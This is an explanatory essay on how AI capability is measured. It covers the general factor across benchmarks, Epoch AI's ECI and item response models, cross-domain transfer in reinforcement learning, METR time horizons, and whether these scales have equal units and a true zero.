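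The second component was only slightly larger than it would be in random data. Models scored high on it if they did well at operating computers and office tasks but relatively badly at interpreting video and the hardest mathematics. The five models at one end were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five at the other were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The OpenAI group includes both the powerful GPT-5 and the small GPT-4o-mini, so the component doesn't simply reflect overall strength.

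Components must be unrelated to one another, so if every weight in the first is positive, some in the second must be negative. The negative weight for mathematics therefore means that Claude models were worse at mathematics than their overall level would suggest, not that learning to operate a computer makes a model worse at mathematics.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found a similar structure in a larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The researchers hid some scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Describing each model with two numbers rather than one gave the best predictions. The paper also cites earlier work that relates the second number to how much a model has trained on the kind of task a benchmark measures.

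Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to do separate work to improve each of many abilities. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all these abilities at once.

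Differences in spending could produce a general factor, g, even if work on one subject never helped with another. Suppose that differences in developers' total spending account for 70% of the variance in scores on every test, and that the rest depends on how much attention each developer gives to that test's subject. If the attention given to one subject is unrelated to the attention given to another, every pair of tests will correlate at 0.7. The resulting general factor would be as strong as the one found in many AI studies.

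AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text but overtook programs specialized for many language tasks.

The difference affects how long broad progress can last. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for every improvement, so AI can keep improving at most things only while they have the money to work on most things. Abilities that nobody pays for would fall behind. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as a little evidence for this world, and companies' large spending on specialized training data as somewhat stronger evidence. But the spending is inconclusive, because companies might buy specialized data even if it improved their models in general.

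### Claude at software and mathematics

If the Claude component reflects what Anthropic chooses to work on, it should persist from one model to the next. Epoch AI can check this with separate versions of the ECI for software engineering and mathematics, described in its *Domain-specific ECI*. These versions keep the difficulty that the general ECI assigns to each benchmark, but estimate a model's ability from its scores in one domain only. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

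In most generations, Claude models have done better at software engineering than their general ECI would predict, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026). They have done worse than predicted at mathematics, but this gap may be narrowing. It was larger for earlier models and less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and GPT-5 (2025) are 20 points apart on the scale.

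A lead in software that lasts several generations is hard to explain as noise, and it fits Anthropic's known focus on programming. If the deep view were entirely right, no company's models should have a lasting specialty. The shrinking gap in mathematics is harder to interpret. Anthropic may have put more work into mathematics, as the contingent view suggests, or general improvements may have made such work less necessary.

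Epoch AI scales the software and mathematics versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. The scores can therefore show only which models are unusually good or bad in a domain, not whether AI as a whole has improved faster at software or at mathematics. Some of the scores are also based on only two benchmarks per domain.

### Taking one subject out of the training data

Developers usually add training data to improve an ability, but in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed data to weaken one. It excluded material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with that material. The previous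 model scored 33%, according to The Next Web (October 2026).

The comparison between the two versions of the new model is more informative because they were otherwise similar. Removing the hacking material from training doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. So some of the model's hacking ability came from training on hacking, and its general ability didn't fully make up for the loss of that training.

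But the filtered model kept most of the ability and was still 48 points ahead of its predecessor. Much of this probably came from skills learned elsewhere, especially in programming. To break into a program, a model has to read code, work out what it does and notice mistakes, which are all part of ordinary software work. The result is good evidence that programming skill carries over to hacking, but much weaker evidence that a single ability underlies performance on all tasks, because hacking and programming overlap so much that Thomson's theory predicts the same result.

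The model may also have learned about hacking from training data that Moonshot did not remove. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes removals from reinforcement learning and from mid-training, a stage that follows the initial training on general text. If Moonshot removed nothing from the initial text, the model had probably already been trained on a good deal of material about computer security. The new model may also differ from the previous one in many ways besides its cyberattack data, which weakens the comparison between them.

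The previous model, Kimi K3, is a better example of separate abilities. It came close to leading American models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. British and American government institutes tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored well below the leading American models, which averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, as a possible reason. A model trained this way could match the stronger one on common kinds of question but not on rarer ones. A single number based on the popular benchmarks would have greatly overestimated K3's hacking ability.

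### Training on one subject and testing on another

Experiments on transfer, the effect of training in one domain on performance in another, come closest to separating the possible causes. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train copies of one model on different subjects, then test every copy on every subject. Each copy should improve on every subject in the deep world, but only on its own subject in the contingent world.

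In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. They gave each copy 5,000 problems in mathematics, science, logic or mixed puzzles. The logic problems were about islands where some people always lie and the others always tell the truth. The table gives the change in each test score in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
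|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The average gain was 39 points in the subject that a copy had trained on and 12 in the others. This gap weakens the case for the deep world, although every change was positive. Training on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on any other subject raised the logic score by at most 13 points.

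Some of the transfer may have little to do with reasoning. The science test, GPQA, offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model began at around 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics or logic, its score rose but stayed below 25%. The model could have made those gains by learning to finish an answer in the required form, without getting any better at science.

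The order of training also mattered. A copy trained only on science scored 38% in science. Training on mathematics afterwards cut this to 25%, but training on mathematics first raised it to 41%. If the scores reflected a single ability that grows with training, the additional mathematics training would not have lowered the science score.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar divide with larger models and six subjects. They trained each copy until its scores stopped rising, so that learning the answer format would not explain the differences between subjects. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other subjects. Scores in logic, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output improved substantially only after training on the same subject. On puzzles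 about who lives in which house, three models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less, while a model of the same size trained on all six subjects scored 39%.

Both groups of researchers suspect that the difference comes from the initial training on general text. The web contains a lot of mathematics and code, so a model may already have the relevant skills and need only a little further training to use them. Logic puzzles are rarer, so the model has to learn more of the skill from scratch. This would explain why Cheng and colleagues saw more transfer to easy mathematics and programming tests than to hard ones.

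Transfer looks weaker in models that had already learned to follow instructions or to reason. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points on the kinds of task used in training and fell by 3.2 points on other tasks. On those other tasks, scores fell for twelve models and rose for six, with changes ranging from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

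Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained an average of 11 points in mathematics, 6 in programming and none on tests of law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model themselves. Training on mathematics or programming again did not help with law, finance and medicine. Training on general knowledge questions helped with mathematics but made the model slightly worse at knowledge questions, which none of the simple theories would predict.

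Training on one subject can help or harm performance on others, depending on the model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning on mathematics also helped with other tasks, whereas training a model to imitate worked solutions often harmed its performance outside reasoning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics had almost no benefit for programming or science, and that larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

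Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model, both before and after training, and sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy that was absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question, though a larger sample of earlier answers might have included some of these strategies.

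On one programming question, for example, the original model used three strategies. After training, it always used the same one, a fast search through sorted values. This helps the model on other tasks where that strategy works, but hurts it on tasks that need a strategy it has almost stopped using. The pattern resembles Thomson's theory in that training on one task helps with others that use the same abilities. But in Thomson's theory abilities add up, whereas a model that uses one strategy more often uses others less, so training can also make it worse at some tasks.

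Transfer seems to be largest between similar tasks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes models trained in six simulated social settings. The two largest transfer gains were between two settings that both involved haggling over a price. Training in one raised the score in the other from 0.17 to 0.49, and training in the other raised the score in the first from 0.32 to 0.50.

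### Habits that help with many tasks

Two experiments at the data company Surge AI suggest that a model can also learn ways of working that apply to many subjects. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a large model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores rose by 5 to 20 points on all six other programming benchmarks they tried. Before training, half of the model's failed attempts on one of these benchmarks had passed at least 86% of the required checks.

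Near misses help explain how scores can rise together. A benchmark that counts only complete solutions gives no credit for a solution that is 86% complete, so a model that becomes slightly more careful may start passing many tasks on many benchmarks at once. This can look like a jump in general ability even if the model has learned little except to check its work.

In the other experiment, the training and the test came from different fields. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a Qwen model on 363 office tasks, such as comparing contracts with spending records. None involved software engineering, but the model's score on a software benchmark rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model also became more careful, running formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and adding about a quarter as much code on average.

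This is the best evidence here for transfer between distant fields, but it comes from one model and one training run. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, at office tasks. Some of the careful habits may have come from Kimi K2.6, which could have learned them from programming. Ritchie and colleagues did not test the two stages separately.

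The experiments fit neither of Epoch AI's worlds in its pure form. Training on logic puzzles improved mathematics and training on office work improved programming, which would not happen in the contingent world. But in the deep world, training on mathematics would not have left law and medicine scores unchanged or lowered a model's science scores. Overlapping skills, plus a few habits that are useful almost everywhere, explain the results better than either world does.

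Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs, so the leading companies may get more or less transfer. Reinforcement learning is also only the last stage of training, and a broad ability could form earlier, while a model is learning from general text. These experiments would reveal that ability only indirectly, through how readily the model improves at mathematics and programming.

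### Shared data and computing power

Krakauer lists further possible causes of the general factor in AI. Companies train their models on much of the same internet text, and later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. He contrasts these with a shared mechanism, such as the transformer, the design nearly all language models use.

Text or a design that every model shares can't produce a general factor by itself, just as an ability that every model has can't. But the amount and quality of training text differ between models. A company that collects twice as much of the web gets more text on both law and biology, so its model's scores in both subjects rise even if learning one doesn't help with the other.

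Shared training data could still affect how abilities are grouped. If most web pages about chemistry also contain some mathematics, every model that learns more chemistry from the web will also learn more mathematics. The correlation between the two would then be partly due to how subjects are mixed on the web. It might weaken if developers relied more on data they produce for one subject at a time.

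Computing power is the most obvious common cause, because companies have used more of it in almost every generation of models. But scores could rise together for this reason in either of the two worlds, so the growth in computing power doesn't show which one we are in. The shared rise looks deep if a company spends the extra power on predicting general text and the model gets better at everything, and it is contingent if the company has to divide the power among hundreds of separately trained skills.

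The best available check on whether computing power explains the correlation between tasks uses model size as a rough substitute for computing power. In Kearns's data, size explained some of the correlation but not most of it. Computing power may still explain some of the rest, because a small model trained on more text can take as much computing power to train as a large one.

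## Whether the scale has equal units and a true zero

Overlapping skills may be enough to put AI models in a rough order, but many claims about progress need more than that. In November 2026 METR, after a study inside Anthropic, concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on a benchmark index that Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* identifies as the ECI. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden jump, with no change of pace before or after it. We have to compare the sizes of steps at different points on the scale to tell a jump from a faster pace, or to say that progress doubled in speed.

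### How Epoch AI calculates its index

The ECI comes from an item response model, a kind of statistical model first developed to compare students who took different exams. It predicts a score from the gap between a test-taker's ability and a test's difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this equation:

Score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic curve σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number x into a fraction between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit below the difficulty should score 27%, and a model two units above it should score 88%.

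A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the published index. A model needs to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08.

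Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, so the method has to link models that never took the same test. Suppose three tests each have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test and 27% on the middle one, so the middle test is one unit harder than the easy one. Model B scores 50% on the middle test and 27% on the hard one, so the hard test is one unit harder than the middle one. Any model that scores 50% on the hard test is then two units ahead of Model A, even if the two have no test in common.

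Real scores never fit together so neatly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, after leaving out models with three scores or fewer. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, but keeps the same curve.

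The scores do not determine a zero or a unit. If we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the gaps between them stay the same, and so do the predicted scores. If we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope, the predictions don't change either. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

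The highest score so far is 174, which Epoch AI reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026. Percentage differences between scores depend on where Epoch AI chose to put zero, so they don't measure how much more capable one model is than another. Fable's score is 16% higher than GPT-5's, but it would be 48% higher if Epoch AI had set its two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150. The scale has no maximum, and comparing Fable with people would require a version of the index that includes human baselines. The ratio of two gaps between scores is the same for any choice of zero and unit. Fable's 24-point lead over GPT-5 is 1.2 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that ratio is meaningful only if the index has equal units.

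Ho and colleagues' method assumes that a model's capabilities can be "cleanly captured by a single number", which they say is "of course not the case". They chose this assumption because it was the simplest option and they wanted to see whether it gave informative results. The method predicts scores on most benchmarks fairly well, but it also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the same questions would count about twice as much in the fit.

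### How the curve sets the size of the steps

Suppose that three successive models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark. On the logistic curve, the second step is twice as large as the first, so progress seems to have doubled. But many other curves also rise from 0 to 1. The complementary log-log curve, 1 − e^(−e^x), leaves 0 slowly and approaches 1 quickly, and it makes the second step only about 1.4 times as large as the first. Its mirror image, the log-log curve, makes the second step more than twice as large.

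| Curve | Step from 27% to 50% | Step from 50% to 88% | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Straight line between 0% and 100% | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Log-log | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |

All four curves put the models in the same order, but the amount of acceleration depends on the curve. With other scores, the choice of curve can also determine whether the pace changes. For example, if the models had scored 12%, 50% and 80%, the second step would be 30% smaller than the first on the logistic curve but about the same size on the log-log curve.

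Sometimes the data can rule out a curve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of chess ratings, which originally used the bell curve and later moved to the logistic because weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted. AI benchmark scores are so far too few and too noisy to rule out a curve in this way. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted just as well. Its R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) was 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the logistic.

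The curve affects particular steps more than the overall picture. Lewis reports that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a graph of ranks over time would look much like the graph of the index. This is reassuring about the models' order, but it doesn't show that the index has equal units, because ranks don't have them. A company could make the top rank climb faster just by releasing its next improvement as a hundred small updates.

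Defenders of equal units have a better argument based on overlapping tests. In the example with three tests, A scored 50% on the first and 27% on the second, and B scored 50% on the second and 27% on the third. If all three tests have the same curve and slope, the difficulty must rise by the same amount from the first to the second as from the second to the third, because each step lowers a system's score from 50% to 27%. This holds for a logistic, log-log or any other rising curve. With enough overlapping scores, researchers could also work out differences in slope. The data would then determine everything about the scale except its zero and unit, which are also arbitrary on the Celsius scale.

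This argument fails if the tests have curves of different shapes, which Lewis thinks is likely. A benchmark of very easy and very hard tasks, with nothing in between, would have a curve that rises, stays level near the middle and rises again. A gain from 40% to 60% on it could take a much larger improvement than the same gain on a benchmark with evenly spread tasks. If every benchmark can have its own curve shape, the scores determine only the order of the models.

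### Whether the ECI is linear

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear. In its view, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of the trend means progress has sped up or slowed down. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

Lewis thinks that no existing measure of AI capability in general has equal units and a true zero. A claim about the size of a difference has to hold both when we go from the score to what the test measures and when we go from there to what we care about. It does in sprinting, since someone who takes twice as long to run 100 meters is about half as fast. In football, we can measure how fast a player runs, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. Ranking requires a much weaker connection between the score and what we care about, so a higher score on a mathematics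 test is still a good sign of more ability in mathematics.

The GPT models are an awkward case for the index. In a version of the fit that included older models, GPT-4 was about 0.6 units ahead of GPT-3, and GPT-5 was about 1.0 ahead of GPT-4, but many people had found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that there were more notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the total change harder to notice, or that the estimates for early models were unreliable because they had few scores. Lewis thinks that the step sizes are by-products of the modelling assumptions and need not match anyone's impressions. Impressions have no agreed unit either, so they can't show which step was larger. The mismatch still matters because Epoch AI itself explains equal steps in terms of how impressive they are.

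An apparent acceleration in 2024 raises a larger version of the same problem. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and about 0.69 a year afterwards. Reasoning models appeared later that year and probably contributed. But Lewis points out that the tests changed too. Many new benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. If the new tests emphasized the new models' strengths, the index could rise faster without any general acceleration.

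Steeper slopes alone don't prove this. The statistical model includes slopes so that a more sensitive test does not make AI models look more capable, and Lewis accepts that the pattern would also fit a real acceleration. But the method for finding accelerations falsely detected one 38% of the time, on average, when Ho and colleagues tried it on simulated histories that had none.

The psychologist Joel Michell's more basic objection is that psychologists treat abilities as quantities, like length or mass, without testing whether abilities have that structure. Using C in an equation also assumes that capability is a quantity. A good fit is some evidence for this, but different assumptions about the amounts can fit equally well, as the straight line and the logistic show.

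Lewis also describes a strange consequence that Michell noticed. If better tests removed all uncertainty about whether a model will solve a question, they would also remove the scale's units. Suppose each question has an ability level above which models always solve it and below which they never do. A model that solves ten questions is then ahead of a model that solves nine, but the scores don't show how far apart the questions are. The distances on a real scale come from questions that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

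Uncertain results may carry information about distance on the scale. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 60%, the difference may reflect how close each problem is to the limit of the model's ability. But some of the uncertainty in benchmark scores comes from ambiguous questions and marking errors, which are unrelated to the size of a step in intelligence.

### What a Rasch model would add

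A model named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch would solve one of these problems. It is an item response model that gives every question the same slope:

Chance of success = σ(C − D)

The main advantage of a Rasch model is that one more unit of capability multiplies an AI model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7 on every question, however hard. On the ECI, slopes differ between benchmarks, so ten more points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. The two benchmarks in effect measure capability in different units.

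With equal slopes, a comparison of two models would not depend on which questions they were given. If B's odds of success are three times A's on one question, they must be three times A's on all the others. If A solves the first question 50% of the time, B should solve it 75% of the time. If A solves a harder question 20% of the time, B should solve it about 43% of the time. Researchers can check such predictions, so a Rasch model would partly meet Michell's demand for a test. It would also bring the scale closer to the fourth claim, independence from the choice of tests, at least for tests made from questions that fit the model.

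The Rasch model even has a ratio scale if we convert each capability C to a strength, e^C. Doubling an AI model's strength doubles its odds of answering each question correctly, and an AI model with zero strength never answers any correctly. But steady progress in C is accelerating progress in strength. The Rasch model fits equally well with either number, so we can't tell from the fit which one is the amount of intelligence.

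Requiring equal slopes would also mean dropping questions whose slopes differ, and a model's good fit is weaker evidence for it when the questions were chosen to fit. The unit would still be a unit of success on those questions. Lewis doubts that a model with odds of 1,000 to 1 of beating another at programming problems is 1,000 times better at programming. Mokken scaling assumes only that the curves rise with ability, so it can use more of the data, but it yields only an order. The ECI lies between the two, with one curve shape for all benchmarks and a different slope for each.

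### Minutes as a unit

Time horizon, the other well-known measure of AI progress, takes its unit from outside the scores. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. For tasks that nobody has timed, it uses estimates. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for each model:

Chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

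Here t is the time people need for the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The equation has the same form as the one for the ECI, but the difficulty of each task is now measured by how long it takes people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses, a two-hour horizon does not mean the model works for two hours, and models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

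Duration has a true zero, so four hours is twice as long as two hours in any unit. Time horizon is therefore a ratio scale for task length, but it is much less clear whether it is also a ratio scale for capability.

The two measures agree well about which models are ahead. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known horizons to find a formula linking them to capability and the rest to check it. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 when they used GPQA Diamond scores alone. Their formula is:

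Time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, with a C of 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, with a C of 2.65. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR results close to both. GPT-5 is 1.05 units ahead of GPT-4 on the capability scale, and its horizon is nearly 50 times as long. Equal increases in C multiply the horizon by the same factor, so the same progress looks steady when measured by C and exponential when measured by horizon. The high correlation can't show which description is right.

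It also doesn't show how far the formula will hold. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. By this rule, Claude Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 would make its horizon about 28 times as long, or more than 80 hours. The longest tasks METR was using in March 2026 took 30 hours, which is too short to check this.

Some of the exponential growth follows from the choice of tasks. Lewis notes that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about 6% more of METR's tasks. The shortest task takes one second, and going from one second to 30 hours takes about 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range, each doubling would cover about 6% of them. The horizon would then grow exponentially if successive models solved steadily more of the tasks.

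### A version update larger than all of history

If minutes measured capability directly, recent progress would look very strange. The first four horizons below are Lee's rounded figures, and the last two are the ones Lewis uses.

| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 36 | 3.3 |
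| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 140 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | 113 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 426 | 1.3 |

Opus 4.6 scored 426 minutes higher than Opus 4.5, which was only 293 minutes above zero. If the scale is read literally, as Lewis observes, a single version update was a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the same update looks much more ordinary, at 1.3 doublings compared with 9.2 between GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, but the problem doesn't depend on that, because anything that doubles every six months gains as much in the latest six months as in all the time before.

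Defenders of minutes as a unit can reply that users care about time. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a system that can do eight-hour tasks may be worth twice as much as one limited to four-hour tasks. Lewis finds this reasonable as a claim about economic value. But the argument would make time horizon a measure of usefulness, and someone can accept that usefulness doubled without thinking that intelligence did.

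Even the link between time horizons and usefulness is loose. While horizons grew from about one hour to about five, METR's estimate of AI's effect on programmers' speed went only from 20% slower to 20% faster, with many caveats. Naam adds that the length of real tasks AI completed inside OpenAI, at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have if METR's trend had continued. METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are more clear-cut than much office work. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between fields of work, so the measured horizon depends heavily on the kind of task.

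Lewis suggests that the horizon may grow exponentially because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An amateur might need weeks for a mathematics problem that a doctoral student solves in an hour, but few people would conclude that the student has hundreds of times the mathematical ability. If task time does grow this way, each doubling of the horizon would be an equal step in capability, and we should measure capability in doublings instead of minutes.

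How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired professionals at maintenance tasks from METR's code. If the people doing the tasks had needed half as long for each one, all horizons would halve and their ratios would stay the same. But if familiarity saves a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones, the ratios would change too.

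Doublings don't seem to be equal steps for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, allowing difficulty for AI to rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian estimated difficulty with an item response model, so these results also depend on an assumed curve, but that assumption can't easily explain such a large flat stretch.

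Human time also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a machine. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, and always failed at another third. If human time were a good measure of difficulty, GPT-5 should have had similar chances of success on all of them.

### How reliable the horizons are

A model's lead can also depend on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that when METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, the model had a record horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. Each model has its own β, so one model's success can fall more steeply with task length than another's, which makes their curves cross.

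In a March 2026 post on its assumptions, METR (2026) tried giving all models the same β. The curves then never cross, and if one model's horizon is twice another's at 50% success, it is also twice as long at 80%. The equation becomes a Rasch model in which the logarithm of human time is the difficulty. Of the versions METR tried, this one best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. This is the most encouraging evidence so far that AI systems could share a common unit, though only for one family of tasks. METR's more modest explanation is that the noise added by estimating a separate β for each model outweighs the benefit.

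The estimate for Opus 4.6 shows how much a time horizon can depend on the curve fitted to the data. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and dropped to 50% success at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves changed the estimate by a factor of up to about 1.5.

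The choice of tasks mattered even more. Without the tasks METR has made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public AI research tasks. The full confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. So even if the 293-minute horizon of Opus 4.5 were exact, the horizon of Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about the same to thirteen times as long.

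METR has tried to keep up with stronger models by adding tasks. A larger set in January 2026 changed many estimates, though METR found that most stayed within their earlier confidence intervals. In May it added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. So although METR's measure has a clear unit, it is least reliable for the strongest models.

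### The search for a zero

METR has also proposed a measure in dollars, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and people achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and people are cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People needed about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

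The scale has a meaningful zero, where the AI is not the better choice at any budget. But the result depends on prices. METR assumed that people cost $150 an hour. If wages rose and nothing else changed, an AI model that could make some progress would get a longer horizon.

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone tried to locate the zero point of intelligence in a 1928 article, *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement*. On a scale he had built from children's test results, older children had a higher average score and a wider spread of scores, and the spread increased linearly with the average. Thurstone extended this line down to the point where the spread would be zero. Since a spread cannot be negative, he took that point as zero intelligence. It fell at around the time of birth.

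Suppose five-year-olds average 40 points with a standard deviation of 8, and ten-year-olds average 70 with a standard deviation of 11. The standard deviation falls by 1 for every 10-point drop in the average, so it would reach zero at an average of −40. Counted from there, the averages become 80 and 110, and it seems to make sense to say that ten-year-olds have about 1.4 times as much intelligence as five-year-olds.

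But the method finds a zero only if the scale already has equal units. The standard deviation is 10% of the average at both ages when scores are counted from the new zero. If we take the logarithm of every score, which keeps all the children in the same order, the standard deviation becomes almost the same at both ages. A line through equal standard deviations never reaches zero, so the method can't find an absolute zero on this scale.

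Later work on school tests made the difficulty worse. Thurstone's way of linking tests for different ages usually gave a spread of scores that grew as children got older, but some scales based on item response models in the 1980s gave one that shrank. Extending a shrinking spread to the point where it reaches zero, as Thurstone did with a growing one, would put the scale's zero above the oldest children. Test makers did not adopt Thurstone's zero, and IQ tests still set the average at 100 by convention.

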